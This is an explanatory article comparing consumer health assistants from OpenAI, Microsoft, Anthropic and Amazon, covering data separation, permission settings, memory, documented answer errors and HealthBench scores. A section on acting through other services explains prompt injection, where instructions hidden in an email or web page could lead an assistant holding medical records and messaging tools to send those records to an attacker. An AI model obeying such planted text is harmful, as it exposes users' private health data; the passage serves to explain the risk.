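In January, users could connect medical records and Apple Health only inside the health space. OpenAI stored health chats, files and connected apps separately from the user's other chats. The space had its own memories, which are notes that ChatGPT keeps about a user and applies in later conversations. It also had its own custom instructions, so a user could tell ChatGPT to avoid a sensitive subject in health chats without affecting other chats.

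Information could pass from ordinary chats into the health space, but not back. Suppose a user mentioned a new night job while asking for help with a budget. ChatGPT could take the job into account when the user later asked about poor sleep in the health space. If the user then planned a holiday in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT could not access the record of sleeping pills on their medication list.

OpenAI also kept outside apps off by default in the health space, and users had to give permission again for any app they had already linked to ordinary ChatGPT. Data could leave the space only through an app the user had approved there. Such an app could receive relevant details from a health conversation and, if memory was on, from health memories.

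These protections did not apply to health questions asked outside the health space. ChatGPT suggested moving such conversations there, but users could ignore the suggestion and continue without their connected data.

### Why OpenAI opened it up

More than 70% of testers' health conversations took place outside the health space. OpenAI concluded that health questions often come up in the middle of something else, such as looking for recipes, and that moving to a separate space was an unnecessary step, which the July version removed.

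The 70% figure is good evidence that people did not switch spaces, but weaker evidence that they wanted ChatGPT to read their records in those conversations. Many of the questions may not have needed records, such as the general questions that made up about 40% of Microsoft's Copilot sample. Some testers may have stayed out of the health space on purpose. OpenAI did not break the figure down by type of question or by whether the tester had connected anything.

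The open design still has clear benefits. OpenAI gives the example of planning a family weekend, where ChatGPT can suggest gentler activities because the user was recently injured. The design could also improve safety. Someone with high blood pressure might ask for help with a shopping list that includes a decongestant, which can raise blood pressure further. ChatGPT can now check the user's chart from an ordinary chat, which it could not do in January, but it still has to recognise that the chart is relevant.

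In exchange, users lost the assurance that chats outside the health space would never draw on their records. A person might ask for help with an email to their manager about time off and find a diagnosis in the draft. In January, ChatGPT could not have taken that diagnosis from their records. Conversations that use health data now appear among the user's other chats, and OpenAI has since loosened its promise not to train models on them.

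OpenAI moved testers' earlier health chats and files into a "Health Project", and ChatGPT cannot use that project's memories elsewhere. Other users can create a project with the same memory limit. This only partly restores the old separate space, because ChatGPT can still use connected data outside the project if the user's permission settings allow it.

### Permission prompts

In July, ChatGPT asked for permission by default before using connected records or Apple Health data in an answer. Users could approve that one request or always allow access, which turned off the prompts. They could also type "@Health" in a message to tell ChatGPT to include their health data, which helped when it had not identified the data as relevant.

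The prompt was the closest substitute for the January barrier, because it notified users before health data entered a conversation. It also interrupted them, and people who see the same prompt repeatedly tend to approve it without reading it.

On 14 September, less than eight weeks after the launch, OpenAI dropped the prompt as the default for new connections. Health now follows the setting that the user has chosen for plugins in general, meaning the add-ons that link ChatGPT to other services. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels:

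| Setting | Reading connected data | Taking actions |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks first | Asks before making changes |
| Allow read actions | Does not ask | Asks before making changes |
| Allow low-risk actions (default) | Does not ask | Approves low-risk actions; may ask about or refuse riskier ones |
| Allow all actions | Does not ask | Takes supported actions without further approval prompts |

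Only the "Always ask" setting brings back the July prompt. "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read a medical chart without asking, although the name sounds cautious. People can easily miss this because a new Health connection automatically adopts their general setting, which they may have chosen with a calendar or music service in mind. They can set a stricter level for Health alone.

### What ChatGPT remembers

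ChatGPT does not create memories directly from synced records or device readings, but it can create them from conversations that use this data. In OpenAI's example, a user mentions trying to sleep better because they start work early, and ChatGPT takes that goal into account in later chats.

A blood test result in a synced chart does not become a memory by itself, but if the user asks about it and then discusses how to live with prediabetes, ChatGPT could save the prediabetes as a memory of the conversation. Memory has its own switch, separate from the plugin permissions, so a user who has set Health to "Always ask" might see no prompt when ChatGPT later brings up the prediabetes from memory rather than from the chart.

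People who don't want ChatGPT to refer to a conversation later can use a temporary chat. By default, temporary chats use neither memories nor plugins, so users have to type in any health details they want ChatGPT to consider. Since August, users have also been able to start a personalised temporary chat, which can use both but creates no new memories. If they save the chat, it becomes an ordinary one and ChatGPT can refer to it later.

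### When ChatGPT can act through other services

If a chatbot only answers questions, mentioning a medicine unnecessarily may annoy the user, but nobody else learns of it. When the chatbot can also send messages, that detail may reach someone else.

In the summer of 2026, ChatGPT gained the ability to send messages through Apple Messages on a Mac, find restaurant tables through booking services and, for some subscribers, complete tasks on websites where the user has signed in. All of these can involve health data for good reasons. A restaurant may need to know about a nut allergy, but it does not need the hospital note that recorded it.

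In OpenAI's example, a user asks ChatGPT to send a running partner a training plan based on Apple Health data. The partner needs the distances and rest days. But the user hasn't specified how much health information to share, so the plan might also explain that the rest days are there because the user's resting heart rate has gone up, which the user may not want the partner to know.

Attackers can also exploit the connection through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email or web page in the hope that the assistant will treat them as the user's own. If the assistant can read the email and the user's medical records, and can send messages, a successful attack could make it send the records to the attacker. The risk comes from combining these abilities, so each plugin the user adds can increase it.

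OpenAI runs additional checks before ChatGPT takes an action in another plugin that could disclose health information. The checks are meant to establish whether the sharing matches what the user asked for. ChatGPT may then refuse the action or ask the user to confirm it. Earlier approvals do not override these protections. OpenAI tests the protections through red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but its descriptions of the safeguards include no failure rates.

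Checking whether a disclosure fits the user's request works best when the mismatch is obvious, as when a request for a dinner reservation leads to an email containing lab results. It is harder when the message goes to the right recipient but one sentence discloses too much. Asking the user to confirm helps in that case only if they read the whole message before approving it.

Since November, Health has been available to Dots, which can use the user's connected apps and work on tasks between conversations, when the user may not be present. A person who asks a dot to organise a month of training will not watch every step, so the automatic checks matter more than they do in an ordinary chat.

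### Copilot Health, Claude and Health AI

Copilot Health still has the kind of separate space that OpenAI gave up. When people first use it, they can let it review their earlier Copilot conversations about health and decide what to keep. Microsoft offers this review only once, while OpenAI's January version could take context from ordinary chats at any time, so Microsoft's separation is stricter in this respect.

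Copilot Health stores the details that users choose to keep in a Health Profile, a short summary of facts such as their age, sex, medical history and goals. When someone asks about a headache, it might check the profile for a history of migraines. Users can change the profile by chatting, for instance by asking Copilot Health to save details of a knee replacement. They can also turn off personalisation and memory, which stops Copilot Health from storing information in the profile.

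A short profile is easier to check than a full chart because users can read all of it and notice a mistake. The same is true of the list of conditions, medications and family history that ChatGPT prompts users to review during setup.

The Copilot Health home page shows cards with observations that Microsoft calls "insights". These can include sleep trends, follow-ups to earlier conversations or small actions for the week. Users can tap a card to discuss it or dismiss it, and Copilot Health considers dismissals when it generates new cards. The first cards cover common health topics and become more personal as the user adds data. ChatGPT also sends updates when it detects a new trend. Since late September, its users have been able to tap a chart or record for an explanation without typing a question.

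Because Microsoft keeps Copilot's health data separate, someone who plans meals in ordinary Copilot has to mention their food allergy again, even if it is in their Health Profile. OpenAI set out to remove this inconvenience.

Claude has no separate health space. Subscribers switch on a connector and then ask about their health in an ordinary chat, as ChatGPT users have been able to do since July. The simplest way for Claude subscribers to keep medical records out of unrelated work is to leave the records connector off until they need it.

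Amazon's assistant, Health AI, is designed for health questions, so it has less need to keep health chats separate from other chats. People can let it review their history before it answers, or ask general questions without sharing any records. Sharing their medication list helps more when they ask whether a new medicine is safe for them than when they ask how a vaccine works.

### How personal data can make an answer worse

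More information does not always improve an assistant's answers. The open design, for instance, lets out-of-date chart entries affect conversations that aren't about health. Suppose a doctor noted that a patient was avoiding gluten while waiting for test results. The tests came back normal and the patient went back to eating bread, but nobody updated the chart. ChatGPT might then leave good restaurants out of its recommendations for months without the user knowing why. In a separate health space, the old note would affect only conversations about health.

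Device readings cause different problems. *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), a Washington Post column in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes giving the January version of ChatGPT Health 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. ChatGPT graded the columnist's heart health F, and raised the grade only to D after the columnist also connected medical records. The columnist's doctor disagreed with the F and considered the risk of a heart attack very low. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, called the assessment "baseless".

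Much of the poor grade came from VO2 max, the most oxygen a person's body can use during exercise. Measuring it properly requires a treadmill and a mask, and an Apple Watch only estimates it. Independent researchers have found these estimates can be too low by an average of 13%. At that rate, a true value of 40 would appear as about 35, which could put a reasonably fit person in a lower fitness category. ChatGPT relied heavily on the estimate even though it also had the columnist's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol.

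ChatGPT also treated a change of watch as a change in health. The columnist's recorded resting heart rate shifted sharply with each new watch, which suggests that the watches measured it differently. If an old watch showed 58 beats a minute and its replacement showed 63 for the same heart, a chart combining their data would show a rise that never happened. An assistant could catch this by checking whether the jump coincided with the new watch before telling the user to see a doctor.

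False patterns can appear even when every device works properly, because there are so many measurements. Suppose an assistant follows 20 unrelated measures and flags any change that would occur by chance only 5% of the time. If nothing about the person's health has changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. Real health measures are often related, so the true figure would differ, but the problem remains. It particularly affects insight cards and automatic updates, because the software looks for something to report when the user hasn't noticed any symptom.

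ChatGPT's grade moved between F and B when the columnist asked for it repeatedly. ChatGPT sometimes left recent blood tests out of its analysis and lost track of the columnist's age and gender between conversations. OpenAI could not reproduce such large swings, but said that ChatGPT might weigh data sources slightly differently each time. Claude's grades varied less, from C to B-. Claude also accepted the VO2 max estimate almost at face value. Anthropic told the columnist that it has no separate version of Claude tuned for health.

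The column covers one person's data, but F and B cannot both be fair summaries of the same health, whoever was right about the columnist's heart. Asking for a grade may have made the inconsistency worse, since medicine has no standard A-to-F scale for the heart and both chatbots invented one. They could have declined to give a grade, as they did when the columnist asked for an age of death.

ChatGPT handled narrower requests better. The columnist liked its charts of the watch data and found it useful for questions such as how activity levels had changed after having children. Such questions can be answered from the data without a medical judgement. OpenAI has replaced the models behind ChatGPT several times since January, so the grades are weak evidence of how the current version would perform.

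### The false pregnancy

Amanda Caswell described another error in the Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT Health told me I'm pregnant (I'm not)*, published the day after the July launch. She typed that she had irregular cycles, night sweats, mood swings and exhaustion, and ChatGPT inferred that she was probably in the first trimester of pregnancy. She was actually in perimenopause, the years of hormonal change before periods stop, and her husband had had a vasectomy.

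Calling pregnancy likely was a mistake, because night sweats together with irregular cycles are typical of perimenopause. Pregnancy was still plausible, since it can also cause exhaustion and mood swings, and doctors often check for it when a patient's periods become irregular.

Caswell supplied the symptoms herself, not through a chart or a watch, so the case is poor evidence that connected data misleads ChatGPT. Her records might even have helped, since they would normally include her age. They would have been less likely to mention her husband's vasectomy, which belongs in his chart. Caswell also wrote that she had logged in the week before, so she was presumably not using the version OpenAI had just launched.

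A single case can show that an error is possible, but not how common it is. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, so an error that affected one in a million would still affect about 300 people a week. Journalists are also more likely to write about a false pregnancy than about a correct answer on perimenopause. To find out whether connected data would have prevented the mistake, a tester would have to ask the same question with and without the data, many times each, because the answers vary.

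## How the companies limit and test medical advice

The four companies use different safeguards against bad medical advice. OpenAI trains its models on feedback from physicians. Microsoft steers Copilot Health towards selected sources, Anthropic designed Claude to add caveats and refer users to professionals, and Amazon built clinical protocols into Health AI. All four present their assistants as a supplement to professional care.

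| | ChatGPT Health | Claude health connectors | Copilot Health | Health AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Support care; not for diagnosis or treatment | Explain health data and prepare users for appointments | Inform users and prepare them for appointments; not for diagnosis or treatment | Complement the user's clinicians |
| Clinicians involved | More than 260 physicians | None mentioned at launch | Clinical team and a panel of more than 230 physicians | One Medical's clinical leaders |
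| Main safeguard announced | Training and tests based on physicians' feedback | Disclaimers, stated uncertainty and referrals | Selected sources with citations | Protocols, including for emergencies |

### Stated purposes and disclaimers

When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January, it said the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Microsoft uses almost the same words for Copilot Health. Amazon uses softer wording, describing Health AI as a complement to the relationship between patients and their clinicians, and it lists potential treatments among the subjects Health AI gives guidance on.

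An assistant's stated purpose shows how far the company wants people to rely on it, but does not change the model's answers. If someone asks whether a mole looks cancerous, the answer depends on the model's training and instructions.

At the July launch, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT can still make mistakes and advised people to verify important information and discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider. The advice is sensible, but hard to follow for people who use a chatbot because they can't easily see a doctor.

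When Copilot Health contradicts a doctor, Microsoft tells users to consult a qualified professional. It also asks them to give a thumbs down to any answer that seems inaccurate or unsafe. These reports may help Microsoft improve later answers, but users will rarely flag a wrong answer that sounds convincing.

Anthropic says Claude is designed to include "contextual disclaimers", acknowledge uncertainty and direct users to professionals for personal guidance. A warning that fits the question is more useful than a standard line about AI making mistakes, which people soon stop reading. For example, if a pregnant user asks about an HbA1c result, Claude could explain that the test is less reliable during pregnancy. But Claude can only acknowledge uncertainty it recognises, and it largely failed to recognise the uncertainty in the Apple Watch's VO2 max estimate.

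### Physician feedback

OpenAI's physicians judge whether example answers are accurate, clear, complete and suitably cautious. They also describe what a good answer would do and point out failures. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that researchers turn this feedback into criteria for grading the models. The group of more than 260 physicians covers 60 countries, 49 languages and 26 specialties. It had given feedback more than 600,000 times by January and had reviewed over 700,000 answers by June.

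ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week, so the physicians see only a tiny share of its answers. The value of their work depends on whether the model applies the lessons to new cases. If they mark down answers that recommend ibuprofen to people with kidney disease, the model should also learn to warn those people about naproxen, a related drug with the same risk. It probably will, but training cannot guarantee this.

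Microsoft has an internal clinical team and an outside panel of more than 230 physicians from over 24 countries. Gross and colleagues say the panel provided medical expertise and safety feedback, but do not say how many answers it reviewed. The two companies' panels are similar in size, but we can infer little from that about whose answers were checked more thoroughly.

### Sources, certification and protocols

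Copilot Health favours information from credible health organisations in 50 countries. Microsoft's clinical team checks these organisations against principles from the National Academy of Medicine, a US body that advises on health. Answers include citations with links, and users may also see cards written by experts at Harvard Health.

Using reputable sources makes Copilot Health less likely to repeat a claim from a supplement seller, and the links let users check what they read. But the model may still summarise a good source incorrectly or apply it to the wrong person. For example, a reputable website may list 4,000 mg as the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen for adults, and Copilot Health could repeat that figure to someone with liver disease, who may need a much lower limit. Harvard Health cards avoid summarising errors because experts wrote the text, but the cards are not tailored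 to individual patients.

Copilot Health is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. An independent body checked how Microsoft builds, governs and improves the AI behind the product. The certificate is evidence that Microsoft has procedures for dealing with risks and errors, but it does not measure how often Copilot Health gives wrong answers.

Amazon says One Medical's clinical leaders helped develop Health AI at every stage and built in safety guardrails and protocols, including ones for emergencies and sensitive situations. If a member reports concerning symptoms or meets certain clinical criteria, Health AI recommends a level of care. Amazon did not publish the criteria with its announcement, so outsiders cannot judge whether they are strict enough.

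A protocol can be more predictable than training. For example, it might require the assistant to give emergency advice whenever a user reports chest pain with breathlessness, whatever else they ask. But the software still has to recognise the symptoms, and a user may write only that climbing stairs has become harder lately.

OpenAI used physicians' feedback to shape how urgently ChatGPT encourages people to see a clinician. Too little urgency can delay treatment, while too much sends people to hospital unnecessarily and may teach them to ignore the advice. The Mount Sinai team tested how well ChatGPT Health judges this urgency.

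### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench is a benchmark of realistic health conversations that OpenAI created with its physicians. The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation, and a second language model grades that reply against a rubric that physicians wrote for the conversation.

The rubric gives positive points for things a good answer should do and negative points for things it should not do. The grader decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is then:

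score = points for all criteria met, including negative ones ÷ total positive points available

Suppose a 68-year-old with kidney disease asks whether to take ibuprofen for a sore knee. This invented rubric offers 20 positive points:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys | +8 | Met | Not met |
| Advises checking with a doctor or pharmacist | +5 | Met | Met |
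| Asks what other medicines the user takes | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests an alternative, such as acetaminophen | +3 | Met | Met |
| States that the usual dose is safe for this user | −7 | Not met | Met |
| Points earned | | 16 | 5 |
| Score | | 80% | 25% |

Without the false reassurance, answer B would have earned 12 points and scored 60%, even though it never mentions the kidneys. An answer can therefore score fairly well while missing the most important point. A benchmark's overall score is an average over many conversations, so a score of 60 does not mean that 60% of the answers were safe.

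OpenAI contrasts this method with exam-style questions. An exam can test whether a model correctly answers that ibuprofen affects the kidneys, but a rubric can also be used to credit a response for asking a useful question or explaining the risk clearly. Because a model does the grading, OpenAI can mark thousands of long answers whenever it changes ChatGPT. However, the grader can misjudge an answer, and it may have the same weaknesses as the model it is grading.

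Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria that add points, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length, as its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. On HealthBench, a longer answer loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters above that, and a shorter one gains points at the same rate.

The length adjustment raised GPT-6 Sol's score from 47.1 to 53.2. Its answers averaged 977 characters, which is 1,023 under the 2,000-character limit. The adjustment adds 2.99 points for every 500 characters under the limit, so the score rose by about 6.1 points.

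### HealthBench Professional and the 2026 results

HealthBench Professional also uses physician-written rubrics, but it tests tasks clinicians would use a chatbot for, such as research or documentation, rather than patient questions such as what a test result means. Its length penalty is smaller, at 1.47 points per 500 characters.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring progress among the strongest models. OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", where small differences in score no longer reliably reflect quality. It also found that gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on its other internal tests much better than gains on the original did.

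The table gives length-adjusted scores for models that have answered ordinary ChatGPT conversations since Health launched in July:

| Model | Plans | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | Free, until August | 51.4 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | Free and Go, from August | 53.3 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | Plus and Pro, from August | 55.0 | 54.0 |
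| GPT-6 Luna | Free and Go, since October | 54.5 | 60.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Plus and Pro, since October | 53.2 | 60.8 |

In August, The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* pointed out that free users got more chats but a weaker model. Test scores supported this: Luna was almost ten points behind Sol on HealthBench Professional. With GPT-6, that gap has disappeared, and Luna is slightly ahead on the original HealthBench. Paying for Plus no longer buys better health answers on these two tests, although it may still help with questions they do not cover.

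People who use Health through Dots may get better answers, because OpenAI launched Dots on GPT-6 Astra, which scored 58.3 on HealthBench and 64.7 on HealthBench Professional.

The GPT-6 scores may not be fully comparable with those from August. OpenAI's September system card lists a HealthBench Professional score of 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the version tuned for everyday chats scored 54.0 in August. Luna's score was 55.7 in the September card and 44.1 in August. OpenAI had kept the July versions of both models for its work and coding tools, and it may also have tested the models at different settings. Part of GPT-6's apparent jump to 60.8 could therefore come from how OpenAI tested it rather than from better answers in ordinary chats.

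At the July launch, OpenAI told users that every GPT-5.6 model had beaten GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional. This is true of the versions listed in the September card, where GPT-5.5 has a score of 51.8, but not of the Luna version that free users received two weeks after the launch, which scored 44.1.

OpenAI's newest everyday models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, scored lower than their predecessors on the original HealthBench. In the September card, Sol was 3.8 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, and Luna was 1.3 points below its predecessor. OpenAI links the drop to shorter answers, which covered fewer of the details in the rubrics. Sol's answers were about 45% shorter and Luna's about 35% shorter. OpenAI adds that these answers were shorter than those it had used to work out the length adjustment.

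A shorter answer could still be better for a worried reader who would not finish a long one, depending on what the model left out. In the ibuprofen example, leaving out the suggestion of acetaminophen does little harm, but without the kidney warning someone could end up in hospital. The average score does not show whether a model made many small omissions or a few serious ones.

OpenAI's claims about GPT-5.5 Instant are harder to reconcile with the scores. In June the company said the free model's performance was comparable to that of its frontier "Thinking" models, which reason for longer before they answer, based on a combined result from several health evaluations, including HealthBench Professional. But GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4 on HealthBench Professional in August, while GPT-5.5 scored 51.8 in September. On the original HealthBench, it scored 51.4 to GPT-5.5's 56.5. Length does not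 explain the difference, because the gap is wider before the scores are adjusted for length. The free model may have done better on other tests in the combined result, or OpenAI may have used different settings in June, but "comparable" was still a generous description of what free users get.

### Comparisons with physicians and checks for errors

OpenAI has also compared ChatGPT with doctors. It asked physicians to write answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared these answers with those of several models. The panel rated 3,500 responses for accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and helpfulness with health decisions.

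GPT-5.5 Instant scored higher than both the physicians and the older models on these criteria. Its answers also had fewer failures, such as missing a warning sign or not asking for necessary context. This is better evidence for a consumer product than a score on clinicians' tasks, because the physicians and the model answered the same conversations.

OpenAI did not state whether the panel knew which answers came from a model. Reviewers might have guessed anyway from the length or layout, and a fluent, well-organised answer can seem more accurate than it is. The comparison also covered only written answers, whereas a doctor in a clinic can examine a swollen leg, notice that the patient is short of breath and arrange a scan. The result supports the claim that ChatGPT writes good answers to health questions, but not that it could replace a consultation.

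In the same month OpenAI reported that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. Automated monitors had checked real ChatGPT conversations, so the figure reflects what people ask. But OpenAI gave only the relative fall, so the current rate could be about 3%, down from 10%, or about 0.3%, down from 1%. At a billion responses a week, even the lower rate would mean three million flagged responses a week. The monitors can also miss errors or flag correct statements.

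The August models also made fewer factual errors. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026), answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna and 68% less common with Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI tested the models on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts and used a language model with web access to look for errors. The published result combines the three fields, so medical answers alone could have improved by more or less.

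### Weaknesses of OpenAI's tests

OpenAI wrote HealthBench, trains the models it tests, runs the tests and reports the results, so it has both the opportunity and a motive to make ChatGPT look good. Even if the testing is honest, developing models with physicians' rubrics may make them better at satisfying rubrics than at helping patients.

OpenAI has made both versions of HealthBench public, so other researchers can run them. OpenAI penalises long answers without telling the models, which lowers many of its own scores. It also reported that GPT-6 Sol's and Luna's results fell. Dataconomy complained that OpenAI had not made its evaluation results available for external review. The complaint is too sweeping for the HealthBench scores, but fair for OpenAI's monitoring of real conversations, which nobody outside the company can repeat.

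Small differences in benchmark scores deserve caution. OpenAI first tested GPT-6 Astra with a faulty configuration and corrected the results almost three weeks later, raising its HealthBench Professional score from 63.4 to 64.7. The software company Vellum had already quoted the uncorrected score. The 1.3-point correction is as large as Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on the original HealthBench.

The choice of questions also matters. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) examined 18,707 consumer questions from six public benchmarks, including the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, for *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*. All four researchers work at Apple, which has its own interest in health data. They had GPT-5.2 classify the questions, and two physicians checked a sample of 80 and found 97% of the labels reasonable.

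Lab results appeared in only 5.2% of the questions, and text copied directly from medical records in 0.6% (110 questions). Both are central to the new assistants, which prompt users to connect this kind of material. A model could do well on the benchmarks without showing that it can read a discharge summary or notice that two hospitals recorded different doses of the same drug.

Rajkomar and colleagues also found that 5.5% of the questions were about managing chronic disease, while chronic conditions were the main reason for 39% of visits to US doctors' offices. The comparison is a little unfair, because people may not ask chatbots about the things they see doctors for. But someone who connects years of records is more likely than the average user to have a long-term condition, so the shortage of these questions still matters.

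Only 4.6% of the questions referred to someone over 65. The true share may be higher, since many older people ask questions without giving their age. According to the paper, the benchmarks provide too little evidence to tell whether models do worse on the neglected subjects. The paper does not test this itself.

Self-harm and suicidal thoughts together made up less than 0.7% of the questions, and most of those came from forum posts, not chatbot conversations. OpenAI partly fills this gap with separate tests in which simulated users hold long conversations about mental health and self-harm. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant on the self-harm test. OpenAI said it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in trials with real users and promised to investigate the discrepancy. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on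 these tests.

None of these tests measures what happens to patients. In the ibuprofen example, answer A scores 80% whether the user follows the advice or takes the tablets anyway. A study of outcomes would have to track people after the conversation and compare them with others who got their advice elsewhere.

### What the other companies publish

Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon launched their consumer products without comparable scores. Anthropic did publish results for Claude Opus 4.5, then its latest model, on two medical benchmarks. MedCalc tests medical calculations, and Stanford's MedAgentBench tests whether an AI agent can complete medical tasks. Claude could run code for the calculations and had extra time to reason. Anthropic also reported that the model gave more correct answers on the company's honesty tests. These results are better evidence of Claude's usefulness to hospitals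 than of how it explains a blood test to a subscriber.

HealthBench scores for newer Claude models do not settle whether Claude or ChatGPT is better. Vellum lists 60.9 on HealthBench Professional for Claude Fable 5, which would put it level with GPT-6 Sol, and 56.6 for its successor, Fable 5.1. However, LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, warns that OpenAI's scores are not comparable with those in Anthropic's system cards because the scoring differs.

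Microsoft has promised to add more advanced AI features to Copilot Health only after "rigorous clinical evaluations" and with clear labels. It cites strong research results from its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, but those results do not transfer to a consumer product. Neither the launch announcement nor the help page gives a score for Copilot Health itself.

Amazon's January announcement contains no test results either. In it, the company says that Health AI uses models on Amazon Bedrock, its service for running AI models, but does not name them, so a user would not know which models' benchmark scores to look up.

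OpenAI's figures cover its models but not the complete Health product. Physicians tested Health with connected data before the July launch, but OpenAI did not publish their results with the announcement. Users therefore cannot tell how often ChatGPT misreads a chart or relies on an old medication list.

### Disclaimers and personal advice

The disclaimers are in tension with what the products offer. Microsoft invites people on its help page to discuss what their symptoms might mean, but says on the same page that Copilot Health is not intended to diagnose. Anthropic designed Claude to refer users to professionals for personalised guidance, yet the connectors let it explain users' own test results. OpenAI's rubrics reward answers that take account of the individual, so a model that gave only general information would lose points.

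The companies can reply that explaining a result is different from making a diagnosis, but many useful answers fall between the two. The distinction is clear in simple cases, such as telling a user that their cholesterol has risen since last year rather than that they have heart disease. But if ChatGPT reads a user's chart and says their tiredness is probably a side effect of a new blood pressure drug, the user will treat this as personal medical advice, whatever OpenAI calls it, and may well stop taking the drug.

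Stricter limits would have drawbacks too. A chatbot that answered every such question with "ask your doctor" would be of little use to someone who couldn't get an appointment, and that person might turn to a worse source. OpenAI is also trying to reduce excessive caveats in its models' answers generally, which makes the answers easier to read but means users depend more on the warnings that remain.

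Some users say relying on ChatGPT harmed them. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* reports that a pastor sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that dangerous recommendations from ChatGPT delayed treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lungs. OpenAI faces a second lawsuit over health advice from an earlier model. These are allegations about older versions, and whether a disclaimer legally protects the company is a separate question. A general warning is unlikely to help a patient once a specific answer has made the symptoms seem harmless.

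## How a user is passed on to a clinician

All four assistants can advise a user to see a clinician, but only Amazon can also supply one. It bought One Medical in 2023 and runs Amazon Pharmacy, so a conversation with Health AI can lead to a diagnosis and a prescription. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have no clinics, so their users have to find care elsewhere. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which patients in US cities waited an average of 23.5 days for a non-urgent physical with a family doctor.

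### A urinary tract infection in Health AI

A hypothetical 34-year-old Prime member in Ohio has needed to urinate every half hour since last night, and it burns each time. She suspects a urinary tract infection.

A user sets up an Amazon health profile with two-step authentication and types their symptoms into the chat box. With the user's permission, Health AI can check their medical records. It can also access relevant health purchases from the Amazon store, such as vitamins and blood pressure monitors.

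Health AI then asks follow-up questions. The useful ones in her case are about fever, back pain, pregnancy and earlier infections, because the answers determine whether she can safely be treated without an examination. For one-off remote consultations, Amazon accepts women aged 18 to 64 who have pain or burning as well as frequent or urgent urination. They must not be pregnant, and they must not have taken an antibiotic for the current symptoms or had another infection in the past 30 days. Amazon tells anyone with severe pain, fever, vomiting or shaking to go to urgent care or an emergency room. It wrote these rules for people who book a consultation themselves, and Health AI may apply them differently.

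The woman qualifies, so Health AI can offer her a One Medical clinician by message, by video or in person. She chooses a message consultation and decides whether to share a summary of her chat with the clinician. If she agrees, the clinician also gets relevant details from her records, such as medications and allergies. Andrew Diamond, One Medical's chief medical officer, told Fierce Healthcare that patients need this choice because some tell an AI things they would not tell their doctor. Amazon does not automatically add the chat to her medical record.

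The clinician decides whether to prescribe an antibiotic, and which one. Amazon lists fosfomycin, nitrofurantoin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole as common options. If the woman's chart shows an allergy to sulfa drugs, the clinician should rule out the last of these. Patients sometimes forget their allergies, even when a careful clinician asks about them.

She can have the prescription sent to Amazon Pharmacy or any other pharmacy. For the next 14 days she can send follow-up messages at no extra cost, but the first available clinician will answer them, and that may not be the one who treated her. If she still has symptoms after more than three days on the antibiotic, she needs to see a doctor in person.

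The woman cannot be treated remotely if she had another infection in the previous 30 days, because a second one so soon can be a sign of antibiotic resistance or an underlying condition. Amazon told Healthcare Dive in January that Health AI recommends an in-person visit for recurring urinary infections. But if a clinic outside the health information exchange treated the earlier infection, Health AI will have no record of it unless she mentions it.

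### Prices and conditions

Amazon offers consultations by message for more than 30 common conditions, including colds, pink eye and acid reflux, as well as for hair loss and anti-aging skin care.

| Service | Price | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Message consultation, Prime offer | Free, up to five per Prime account | Ages 18 to 64, no government insurance, 2026 only |
| Other message consultations | From $29 | Not available in every state |
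| Video consultation | From $49 | Price varies by condition |
| One Medical membership | $199 a year, or $99 with Prime | Covers on-demand virtual care; scheduled visits cost extra |

The conditions in Amazon's *Health AI Introductory Offer* exclude many of the people who need the most care. People covered by Medicare (the government plan for older people), Medicaid (for people on low incomes) or TriCare (for military families) cannot use the free consultations. Amazon promotes the offer to members of Prime Access, its discounted membership for customers with verified low incomes, but members on Medicaid do not qualify.

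Amazon also does not offer Health AI's message consultations to patients who are in Alaska, Hawaii, New Mexico, Kansas, Arkansas, Mississippi, Indiana, West Virginia, Delaware or Vermont during treatment. A household shares the five free consultations. Relatives who share the Prime benefits may be able to see how many are left, and so tell that someone has had one, but they cannot see what it was about.

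The main terms have changed little since March. At the end of October, PYMNTS's *Amazon Fills the Prescription ChatGPT Can’t* (2026) still listed the five free visits. Amazon's *Your health, made easy* gives the same number of conditions and the same 14 days of follow-up, although Amazon now calls the service On-Demand Care instead of Pay-per-visit. The free consultations expire at the end of 2026 unless Amazon extends the offer. After that, a Prime member who needs four message consultations a year would pay at least $116, more than the $99 membership.

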